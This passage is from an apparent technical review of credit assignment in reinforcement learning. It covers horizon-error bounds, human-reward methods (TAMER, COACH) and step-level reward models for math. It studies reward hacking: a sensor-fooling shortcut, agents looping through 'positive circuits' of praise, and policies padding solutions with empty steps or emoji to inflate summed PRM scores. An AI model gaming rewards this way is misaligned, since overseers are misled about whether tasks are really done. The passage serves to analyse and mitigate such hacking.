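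An overseer who knew about the shortcut would score B's stop at 9, and one-step training would also pick B. In general, if the potential equals the value function of the best policy, the action with the highest next reward is always the best one. Credit assignment is then trivial, because the overseer has already done it. Approval in *MONA* plays much the same role as γΦ(s′) here, since it stands in for everything after the present step.

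### How much a mistaken estimate can cost

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, worked out how much an agent can lose when the overseer's value estimates are wrong by ε. They proved that in some tasks, one-step training ends up with a policy whose return falls short of the best by an amount on the order of

γε / (1 − γ)

For k-step training, they proved that the loss is at most on the order of

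γᵏε / (1 − γᵏ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, these expressions come to 9 for one step, 1.44 for five steps and 0.54 for ten. (The proofs give both with an extra factor of 2.)

The second bound comes from adding up the possible loss from each plan. Suppose the agent plans k steps at a time, learning from the actual rewards within those steps and relying on the overseer only for the value of the final state. The overseer may rate the final state of the chosen plan too high by up to ε and that of the best plan too low by up to ε. Both errors lie k steps ahead, so choosing the wrong plan loses at most 2γᵏε. The agent then makes another plan, with the same possible loss discounted by another γᵏ, and so on. The total is at most 2γᵏε(1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + …), or 2γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). A longer horizon lowers this bound because the errors are discounted more and the agent relies on the overseer less often.

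Sun and colleagues constructed an endless corridor with two rows to show that one-step training can lose this much. At each step the agent moves to the next place in either row. Places in the upper row give a reward of 0 and places in the lower row give −1, so the agent should always stay in the upper row. The true values are 0 for upper places and −1 for lower ones, but suppose the overseer estimates −0.51 and −0.49. Each estimate is wrong by only 0.51, yet the lower row looks slightly better. With one-step training the agent picks the lower row every time, and with γ = 0.9 it loses 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

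The corridor also shows a complication in the k-step result. By the overseer's estimates, the best two-step plan is to move to an upper place and then to a lower one. An agent that carries out both steps of each plan receives a penalty of 1 at every second step and loses about 4.3, the most the bound allows. An agent that replans after every step never takes the second step of any plan and loses nothing.

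But replanning is not always safer. Sun and colleagues assume that one policy can be best over the next k steps from every state, which is impossible in their own corridor. Without that assumption, the general bound for an agent that replans at every step is 2γᵏε/(1 − γ). Leaving out the factor of 2 again, this is 5.9 for five steps and 3.5 for ten. The bound still shrinks as the horizon grows, but more slowly.

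Sun and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated control tasks. They trained an expert policy, recorded its attempts, and estimated the value function from the recordings, which gave an imperfect potential. On four tasks that involved balancing poles, hopping and swimming, one-step training produced very little learning, and good results required a horizon of about 20 to 30% of the task's full length. One-step training did well on average on Mountain Car, a simpler task in which a car must get up a hill. When the horizon covered the whole task, shaping with the imperfect estimates still gave better results than the same kind of training without shaping. Ng and colleagues had observed the same with a different learning algorithm.

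Shortening the horizon makes learning easier but makes the agent rely more on the overseer's estimates. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) splits the agent's shortfall into two parts. One comes from imperfect learning on the shaped task and is easier to reduce when the horizon is short. The other comes from relying on the overseer's estimates and can be large when they are bad.

### Errors that change the ranking

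The bounds describe the worst case for errors of a given size, but the size of an error matters less than whether it changes the ranking of the actions. In the two-route example, B is really better by 2. The overseer could underrate B's stop by 1, scoring it at 8, and one-step training would still pick B. At 5, the overseer underrates it by 4, which is enough to put A ahead. Adding 100 to the score of every stop would change nothing, since both first moves would gain equally. (It would matter if one of the moves ended the task, because the potential there stays at 0, as with the lava.)

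More generally, if every estimate is within ε of the true value, one-step training cannot make the agent prefer an action that is worse by more than 2γε. Large errors are therefore harmless where one action is far better than the others, but even tiny errors can reverse a close decision. One such reversal loses little reward, but in the corridor the agent repeats the mistake at every step, and the losses add up.

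### A shortcut or a hack

Now suppose the agent gets the 10 at the end of B by fooling a sensor into reporting that it reached the goal, not by taking a real shortcut. That 10 is worth nothing to the overseer, so B's true total is −2.

The recorded rewards and the overseer's scores are the same as before. One-step training again leads the agent to choose A, because 6 is more than 4, and A is now the right choice. Two-step training leads it to choose the hack, because 8 is more than 6. Training on outcomes alone or using potential-based shaping over the whole task would also lead to the hack. The shaping theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for the reward the agent receives, even if that policy is a hack.

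| | One-step training | Two-step or whole-task training |
|---|---|---|
| B is a real shortcut | Picks A, truly worth 6 | Picks B, truly worth 8 |
| B fools the sensor | Picks A, truly worth 6 | Picks B, truly worth −2 |

The overseer's estimate is further off in the second case. The true value of B's stop is −1, because one more move leads to nothing, so a score of 5 is wrong by 6 instead of 4. The larger error does no harm because A still ranks first.

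The training algorithm receives identical numbers in both cases, so no choice of horizon can allow the shortcut while blocking the hack. A short horizon blocks any plan, good or bad, whose benefit comes later and which the overseer did not foresee. The two can be separated only if the overseer knows more. An overseer who inspected B's stop and recognized the shortcut would raise its score to 9, and one who noticed the fooled sensor would lower it to −1. One-step training would then lead to the right choice in both cases.

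If the overseer cannot tell whether an unforeseen route like B is a hack, the better horizon depends on how common hacks are and how much damage they do. Let p be the probability that such a route is a hack. One-step training always gets 6, while two-step training gets 8(1 − p) − 2p = 8 − 10p on average, so one-step training is better when p is above 0.2. If the hack also causes damage worth 90, the threshold falls to 0.02.

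The protection has limits even when hacks are common. If the agent could fool the sensor in a single move, that move would earn −1 + 10 = 9, and one-step training would pick it over A's 6. *MONA* therefore targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the early steps raise the reward only through later ones. The protection also fails if the preparation for the hack looks like useful work and the overseer scores B's stop above 7, because one-step training then leads the agent to the hack.

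## Experiments with people who reward an agent's recent actions

When people score an agent's behavior while watching it, the scores work well as rewards if the agent maximizes only the next score, but often fail if it maximizes their total over a long horizon. People mostly score what the agent has just done, and an agent that maximizes the total can get a higher one by never finishing the task.

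### How TAMER works

TAMER (training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement) is a method for teaching an agent through a person's rewards and punishments alone. Its inventors, Knox and Stone (2014), describe it in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. It runs in a loop:

1. The person watches the agent and presses one key to reward it (+1) or another to punish it (−1). Pressing faster makes the feedback stronger.
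2. People need a moment to react, so the program spreads each signal over the recent actions that the person may have meant. The shares depend on how long people usually take to react, and add up to the whole signal.
3. A regression algorithm fits a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how much feedback the person would give for action a in state s.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

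MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used TAMER on a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They assumed that a button press could refer to any action from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so each press covered about 18 actions.

TAMER does no other credit assignment. It considers only the present action, so its discount factor γ is 0. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), TAMER treats feedback as roughly the value Q(s, a) of the action under the policy that the person has in mind. This assumes that the person has already thought about the action's consequences.

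Knox and Stone noticed that earlier projects with human reward had also discounted the future heavily. Researchers who program a reward rarely set γ below 0.9, but those who took rewards from people had used values such as 0.7 and 0.75. (One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.)

A low γ forces the trainer to micromanage. With γ = 0, the trainer can use rewards to teach the agent what to do in each state, but not what the task is for, so the trainer has to approve the right move in each place. With γ close to 1, the trainer could in principle give −1 for every move until the agent reaches the goal, and leave the route to the agent. Sutton and Barto think designers should use reward this way. The agent might find a better route than the trainer knows, or a new one if something blocks the old one.

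### Loops of praise

People do not naturally give rewards of that kind. Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to solve Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment overall, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more reward than punishment even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

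This generosity creates what Knox and Stone call positive circuits, which are loops of actions that bring the agent back to where it started with more reward than punishment. If the task ends at the goal and γ = 1, looping forever earns more than any reward for finishing, as in Klassen's chain of four places. Lowering γ reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a loop gives an average reward of 0.5 per step and γ = 0.99, its total discounted reward is about 50, so an agent one move from the goal would do better to finish only if that move earned more than 50. With γ = 0.9, the move would still have to earn more than 5.

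A positive circuit is a case of multi-step reward hacking. The trainer may punish the agent for stepping away from the goal, but the agent still benefits from that step, only because the praise it gets on the way back outweighs any punishment. The agent that rode a bicycle in circles had the same incentive, but its designers had written the faulty reward, whereas here it comes from a trainer's ordinary encouragement.

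To see how much the horizon matters, Knox and Stone took the reward models of 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents with TAMER. They kept each model fixed and trained new agents on it with 15 discount factors (γ), for 4,000 attempts each. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99, meaning that the car never reached the top within 400 steps. Yet for all 19 models, the agents collected more predicted human reward with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. The five failed agents that Knox and Stone watched each kept repeating roughly the same circuit.

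But these trainers had been teaching an agent with γ = 0, and might have rewarded a far-sighted agent differently, so Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which people trained agents with different discount factors from the start. The task was set in a grid of 30 squares with walls, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Knox and Stone asked the trainers to teach a robot "to find the water as fast as possible" and let them choose how.

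The agents used VI-TAMER, which fits the same model of the person's reward as TAMER but then plans ahead with it. About 40 times per move, it goes through every square and updates its value:

V(s) = max over a of [ Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

In a grid this small, the agent behaves almost optimally for the rewards it has learned, so if it performs badly, the problem is what it is maximizing.

Performance fell steadily as γ rose. Agents with γ = 0 reached the goal five times within 300 moves significantly more often than agents with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, but each group had only 7 to 10 trainers. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models (83%) contained at least one positive circuit. (An overview in the same article gives 86.6%, which does not match the count.)

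Some trainers adapted their feedback to γ. With γ = 0, all trainers gave mostly rewards, while with γ of 0.99 or more, most gave mostly punishments. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." But half of the trainers who mostly punished still created a positive circuit.

Punishing every action would remove the loops, since the agent could stop the punishment only by ending the attempt. But this works only if every ending is good. In a later version of the grid, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. In that grid, an agent that receives only punishment does best by jumping into the pit.

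### A task that continues after the goal

Knox and Stone found a better solution, which was to send the agent back to the start each time it reached the goal and count the rewards from later rounds too. Reaching the goal then no longer made the agent lose all the praise it could still have earned, as it does in a task that ends there. If a trainer adds the same bonus to every step of this continuing task, every policy receives it equally often, so the best policy stays the best.

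The change largely worked with 107 new trainers. Agents did about equally well with every γ below 1, and the group with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted agent with rewards from a person.

Two further tests examined whether the agents had learned the goal or only the route. Both used only agents that had learned to reach the goal reliably. The first test started them from ten squares away from the best route, many of which they might never have visited. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten squares, and success was less common at lower discount factors. (The agents with a high γ may also have visited more of these squares during training, which would make the test easier for them.)

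In the other test, an obstacle blocked the usual route two squares before the goal, so the agent had to find a way round.

| Discount factor | Agents that found a way round |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.7 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

The far-sighted agents were clearly more flexible, but more than half of those with γ = 0.99 still failed. A long horizon lets a trainer convey the goal but does not ensure that they do. Many participants said they rewarded the moves they would have made themselves. If a trainer gives +1 for every move on a chosen route and −1 for every other move, the rewards describe only the route, whatever γ is.

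The success also depended on planning over the whole grid. Larger tasks have too many states for that, so most learning algorithms concentrate on states near the agent. Knox and Stone tested a version of VI-TAMER that plans this way. In the continuing task with γ = 0.99, it took an average of 272 moves to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the original. They suspect generous rewards are again the cause. Unvisited squares start with a value of 0, so squares where the agent has received praise look better, and the agent stays near them.

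In the grid with the pit, the weaker planner did better than VI-TAMER when attempts ended at the goal or the pit. Knox and Stone suggest that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. When the reward has a loophole like this, a better optimizer is a disadvantage. They recommend one-step learning for current applications and long horizons for research.

### Feedback that depends on what the agent usually does

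TAMER is based on the assumption that a given action in a given state deserves the same feedback throughout training, but MacGlashan and colleagues showed that people's feedback changes. They asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.

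Each participant watched one of these behaviours for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers recorded the feedback for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The action and the state were identical, but people tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it was not.

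The advantage of an action behaves in the same way. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 8. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, V is about 2 and the middle action has an advantage of +3. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, V is about 8 and the middle action's advantage is −3. The best action's advantage shrinks from +6 to 0, just as people often give less praise for something the agent already does well.

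MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this observation. In an actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their advantages, as in PPO. COACH replaces the critic with a person. After each signal f, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

where α sets the size of the change and ∇π(a|s) is the direction in θ that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore always makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. If f really is the advantage, or differs from it only by an amount that does not depend on the action, the updates on average improve the agent's long-term return, although the program itself never looks ahead.

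One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. Each took less than two minutes to teach. TAMER learned three of the five but failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts, and it tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

A small test showed why. The trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw the ball, then rewarded it for moving forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then moved forward. The single reward was lower than TAMER's estimate for staying, so TAMER reduced that estimate, which fell below its estimate for moving. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

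The robot results come from one expert trainer, so they show that the method can work but not how well it works for most people.

### Adding up comments as if they were rewards

If people's feedback measures how good an action is compared with what the agent usually does, an agent that adds up the feedback over the long term misinterprets it. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested how people expect a learner to interpret their feedback. Participants had to teach dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into a garden. For each of 24 single moves, they chose a response ranging from a mild shock to a few treats.

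Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. In one loop, the dog walks part of the way along the path, cuts back through the garden and starts again. Each move could be rated from −1 to +1, and the loop's six moves earned an average total of +1.20. These loops did not come from a belief that dogs would dislike them, since 35 of the 39 participants said, when asked, that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all.

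Most people gave feedback in one of two patterns. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any move onto the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could earn praise by walking back and forth.

People reduced their praise only slowly as a dog improved. In an earlier report of some of these experiments, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues found that 24 of 37 people still gave the garden loop a net reward after a dog had walked the path perfectly for two simulated days. In a longer version, the average net reward for the loop was no longer clearly above zero after seven perfect days, though people still rewarded the individual steps along the path.

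Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate which actions are right, and do not expect the learner to collect them. A learner that maximises only the next reward behaves the same way under either interpretation, which is why TAMER can work with this kind of feedback.

A long horizon causes trouble, but not because advantages can never serve as rewards. In a task without randomness,

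A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is potential-based shaping with the value function as the potential, so it leaves the best policy unchanged as long as that function stays fixed. Jia and colleagues proved that advantages can serve as step rewards, which is consistent with this. Problems arise because people's feedback differs from exact advantages.

Suppose a dog walks along a path with five places, numbered 0 to 4, and the house is at 4. Each move gives a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted. If the dog already walks straight to the house, a step forward has an advantage of 0. A step back has an advantage of −2, because the dog wastes that move and needs another to make up for it. A step back followed by a step forward therefore has a total advantage of −2, so the dog gains nothing by looping.

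If the trainer is encouraging and adds 1.5 to every score, a step forward earns 1.5 and a step back earns −0.5. A one-step learner still goes forward, because the gap between the two is still 2. But a step forward and a step back now earn 1 in total, so a learner that adds up the scores will go back and forth forever.

Even a trainer who gives exact advantages can create a loop if the dog improves during training. Suppose the dog at first steps forward or back with equal probability, except at place 0, where it can only go forward. From place i it needs 16 − i² moves on average to reach the house, or 12 from place 2 and 7 from place 3. A step from 2 to 3 takes one move but reduces the expected number remaining by five, so its advantage is +4. Later, when the dog normally walks straight to the house, it steps back from 3 to 2 for the first time and receives −2. If the learner still has +4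 on record for the step forward, going back and forth between 2 and 3 appears to earn 2 per round. Both scores were correct when the trainer gave them, but they measure the steps against two different policies, so the values no longer cancel.

COACH avoids this problem because it uses each signal to adjust the policy the person has just watched, rather than storing it as a permanent reward.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues compared the methods on a 10-by-10 grid with simulated feedback. They also included Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adds up expected future rewards, and a variant of COACH that accounts for the discount factor.

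| Method | Feedback is the immediate reward | Feedback marks actions as right or wrong | Feedback is the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Does badly | Works | Has difficulty |
| Q-learning | Works | Works | Works, but without a proof |
| COACH variant | Works | Works | Works |

TAMER does badly with immediate rewards because neither it nor the simulated trainer looks ahead. Q-learning did well even with advantages, which fits the calculation above because the simulated trainer gave exact advantages with no encouragement added.

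Shah and colleagues also argue that adding up right-or-wrong feedback is safe, because a policy that is always right earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is the most any policy can earn. But that sum assumes the task never ends. If the task stops at the goal after four correct moves, an agent that goes straight there earns at most 4, while one that alternates forever between a right move and a wrong one earns about 50 with γ = 0.99. The argument therefore applies only to tasks that continue, and the positive circuits return in tasks that end.

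### Whose route the agent learns

The results with the blocked route are direct evidence that short-horizon training can teach an agent its trainer's plan. None of the agents with γ below 0.9 found another way, although all had learned to reach the goal reliably. They had learned the moves their trainers approved of, and those moves now led to an obstacle.

However, an agent can become better at a task than its trainer. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used a version of TAMER to train agents to play Atari Bowling from the images on the screen, and the agents ended up playing better than their trainers. People can often recognize a good action they could not perform themselves, so the limit on the agent's performance is how well they can judge actions.

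These experiments did not test what happens when that judgement is wrong. The researchers told the trainers what the task was, and in the grids anyone could see the whole map and work out a good route. A trainer who wrongly believed that a wall blocked the shortest route would presumably have taught a longer one. The bounds in the previous section show how much harm such a mistake could do at worst, but not how often people make one.

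A small grid also lets a person judge a move at a glance and lets the program consider every state before the next move. In the repair job, a reviewer may need several minutes to decide whether opening a particular file was useful, and the agent will never see most of the possible states.

A person watching the agent train can also notice that it is going in circles and start punishing it, as some of Knox and Stone's trainers did. People don't have time to watch thousands of long attempts, so designers usually have a step-level reward model do the scoring for such tasks. If that model gives high scores to a loop, it will keep doing so until someone checks.

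## Step-level reward models for mathematical reasoning

Researchers have tested step-level reward models (PRMs) mostly on mathematics, both to pick the best of many finished solutions and to supply the reward in training. PRMs have worked well for picking solutions but have run into problems in training, because the policy learns to exploit whatever the PRM overrates.

### Choosing among finished solutions

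*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is the first full comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. It used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error is the share of problems that a model gets wrong, and the reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems where people found at least one wrong step in the solution. In one such solution, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the right answer, 12.

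One model learned from its own attempts that ended in the right answer, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training | Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
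| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The final answers were about equally good either way, but process supervision led to far fewer reasoning errors. The reasoning figures are rough, since people checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 12.4% is an average across raters, and would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters found it, or 22.8% if one rater was enough.

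Most of the process supervision in this table is imitation, but Uesato and colleagues also tested step rewards in training. They sampled 96 candidates for each next step from the model, kept the one the PRM scored highest, and continued until the solution was complete. They then trained the model to imitate the result. Each step was its own episode, so the training horizon was one step. The final-answer error fell to 12.9%, and the reasoning error was 3.8%. A similar procedure, in which an ORM chose among complete solutions, gave 12.7% and 3.4%, so step rewards had no visible advantage.

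The likely reason is that the ORM had learned to check steps. It was trained only on whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can lead to good results more often.

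Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human judgements of single steps, from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. They used the resulting PRM to choose among solutions, not to train the policy. A version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and the PRM scored each solution by multiplying its steps' probabilities of being correct. The highest-scoring solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote.

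Those results do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the PRM and the ORM learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison on smaller models, with the large PRM standing in for the human labellers. All the small reward models learned from the same solutions and differed only in their labels:

- the position of the first mistake, according to the large PRM
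- whether the large PRM found any mistake at all
- whether the final answer was right

Labels that showed where the mistake was worked best at every dataset size. Final-answer labels worked worst, because solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning are labeled correct.

For a correct solution, the two kinds of label from the large PRM contain the same information. For a wrong one, the process label adds only the location of the first mistake. The gain therefore comes from easier credit assignment for the reward model, not for the policy. The large PRM produced the labels, but a check of final answers determined which kind of supervision did better. Lightman and colleagues think this comparison also explains why Uesato and colleagues, who had fewer than 10,000 step labels, found a tie. In Lightman and colleagues' data, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of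 outcome supervision.

### What a human step label records

The labellers for PRM800K marked steps as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check. A positive step also moves the solution forward. Every other step is negative. In most of the dataset, the labellers stopped at the first negative step. They knew the right answer but did not see a worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them towards one route. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a worked solution. These annotators looked for the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right answer.

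Labels like these record whether a step is sound, but give little information about how much it helps. The PRM800K labellers did distinguish progress from mere correctness, but the scoring rule that gave 78.2% counted neutral steps as positive, so a correct step that makes no progress can score as well as the key idea. In an early phase of the project, each solution continued from a step that the labellers had approved, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made hardly any progress. Approval of single steps was not enough to get problems solved, even though nobody had trained the policy to maximize approval.

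The labels also give no extra credit for correcting an earlier mistake. Uesato and colleagues marked every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, and Lightman and colleagues mostly left later steps unlabelled.

People disagree about how to label steps, even in mathematics. To work on the main part of PRM800K, labellers had to match the researchers' judgements on at least 75% of a screening test. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their data because annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous.

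*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that instead of soundness, some PRMs estimate the probability that a partial solution will end in the right answer, using labels that usually come from rollouts.

### PRMs in 2026

GSM8K and MATH have become too easy to tell strong models apart. In late 2024, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 95.6% on GSM8K and 83.3% on MATH with one attempt per problem. Its MATH score is higher than GPT-4's in 2023, when a PRM chose the best of 1,860 attempts per problem.

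Researchers now also test PRMs directly on finding mistakes. *ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at finding the first mistake in flawed solutions and its accuracy at finding none in sound ones, so a model that approves everything scores 0.

The benchmark also shows that final answers are a poor guide to reasoning on hard problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the last two of which contain Olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from 2024 models, so the rates may differ today, but they suggest that the low error rate on GSM8K understates how often right answers come with wrong steps on harder problems.

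Early PRMs did not do well on this test. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that they generalized poorly to harder problems and often did worse than general language models asked to criticize each step. One reason is that developers usually chose PRMs by how well they picked the best of many solutions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that this selection test checks only the final answer, so a PRM is not penalized for accepting bad reasoning behind a right answer. Developers who optimize for it end up with PRMs that mainly evaluate answers. The same objection applies to the 78.2% result.

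Later PRMs have improved, but good step labels still matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares PRMs on ProcessBench. The PRM with the best overall score had additional large-scale step supervision, while one trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low.

Most developers don't use PRMs in training. DeepSeek tried them for R1 and counted them among its unsuccessful attempts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* finds that nearly all current methods assign credit based on the return of the whole attempt.

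### Adding up step scores

How step scores are combined hardly matters when choosing among solutions. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of the problems when they multiplied the scores and 77.6% when they used only the lowest one. The choice matters a great deal in training, because a policy rewarded with the sum of the scores can pad its solutions to raise it, as described earlier.

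This example compares four solutions. The first has four correct steps, each scoring 1.0. The second has ten steps that each score 0.9. The third has four steps, one of them wrong, with scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 1.0. The fourth is the third with six trivial but true steps added, each scoring 1.0.

| How the scores combine | Four perfect steps | Ten steps at 0.9 | Four steps, one wrong | The wrong solution, padded |
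|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Product | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The sum ranks the perfect solution well below the longer one and the padded wrong solution first. Discounting doesn't fix this, since with γ = 0.9 the ten steps at 0.9 are worth 5.9 and the four perfect steps only 3.4. The average ranks the perfect solution first but still rewards padding, which raises the wrong solution from 0.78 to 0.91. Padding cannot raise the product or the minimum.

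The sum also favours steps that look safe. A PRM may give a bold inference 0.6 and a restatement of the question 0.98. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes policies that shifted toward such steps. They analysed the given conditions thoroughly and cautiously, then made a wrong decision and gave a short answer that left little for the PRM to penalize.

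*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* reports an extreme case of padding. Its experiments used PPO to train a small language model on MATH problems. The reward for a correct answer was added to the sum of step scores from a PRM that had learned from rollouts. In one solution, the policy started with empty headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. It then kept adding steps that consisted of a single word or an emoji. The PRM correctly gave these low scores, between 0.1 and 0.2, but any score above zero raised the total, which reached about 146.

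The results on the MATH test set were as follows:

| Reward in training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 24.9% |
| Right answer only | 30.6% |
| Right answer plus raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answer plus clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Right answer plus clipped differences of step scores | 31.4% |

The raw scores left the model worse than it was before training, and the 11.2% comes from the first pass through the data, before performance fell further. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

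min(score − η, 0)

Most steps then get a reward of zero and bad steps get a negative one, so padding no longer raises the total. But an empty solution also gets 0 from the clipped scores, the most any solution can get, so only the reward for the right answer favours solving the problem. The method in the last row clips the scores and then takes differences between neighbouring steps, the remedy described earlier in connection with potential-based shaping. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* still lists clipping and differences among the remedies for repetition.

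Even the best variant beat the plain outcome reward by less than one percentage point. So most of the work on PRM rewards in this experiment went into undoing the harm they caused. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) similarly concludes that step scores are easier to exploit than outcome rewards.

### The minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method around the minimum. They argue that a solution is only as good as its worst step, and that this is how people already use PRMs when choosing among solutions. Their method, PURE, maximizes the expected value of

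min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

where rₜ is the PRM's score for step t. Let w be the worst step. The return for each step up to and including w is the score of w, because those steps led to it. The return for every step after w is 0.

In practice, PURE replaces each score by a weighted version and leaves the rest of the training code unchanged:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

When T is small, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. With T = 0.1, which they used, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 become about 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002. An ordinary sum of the new values is then very close to the lowest original score.

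Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K and compared the sum and minimum rules. With the sum, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. One attempt from the training data shows why. It began with three sound preparatory steps, followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. The update under the sum made the preparatory steps much more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the policy learned to prepare without solving anything. Using the minimum instead made every step less likely, most of all the first wrong one.

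With the minimum, training on PRM scores alone worked about as well as training on final answers alone. For the main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reported averages are 49.3 with PRM scores and 48.3 with final answers, but the five scores listed for the PRM version average 48.3, so the two are level. Policies trained with step scores needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. Easier credit assignment should speed up learning in this way, though the count of training steps leaves out the human work behind PRM800K.

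Combining the two rewards gave the best average, 53.3, although only a tenth of the problems had a known answer. Nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, a 40-problem test, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other two models, the combination beat PRM scores alone by 2 and 3 points.

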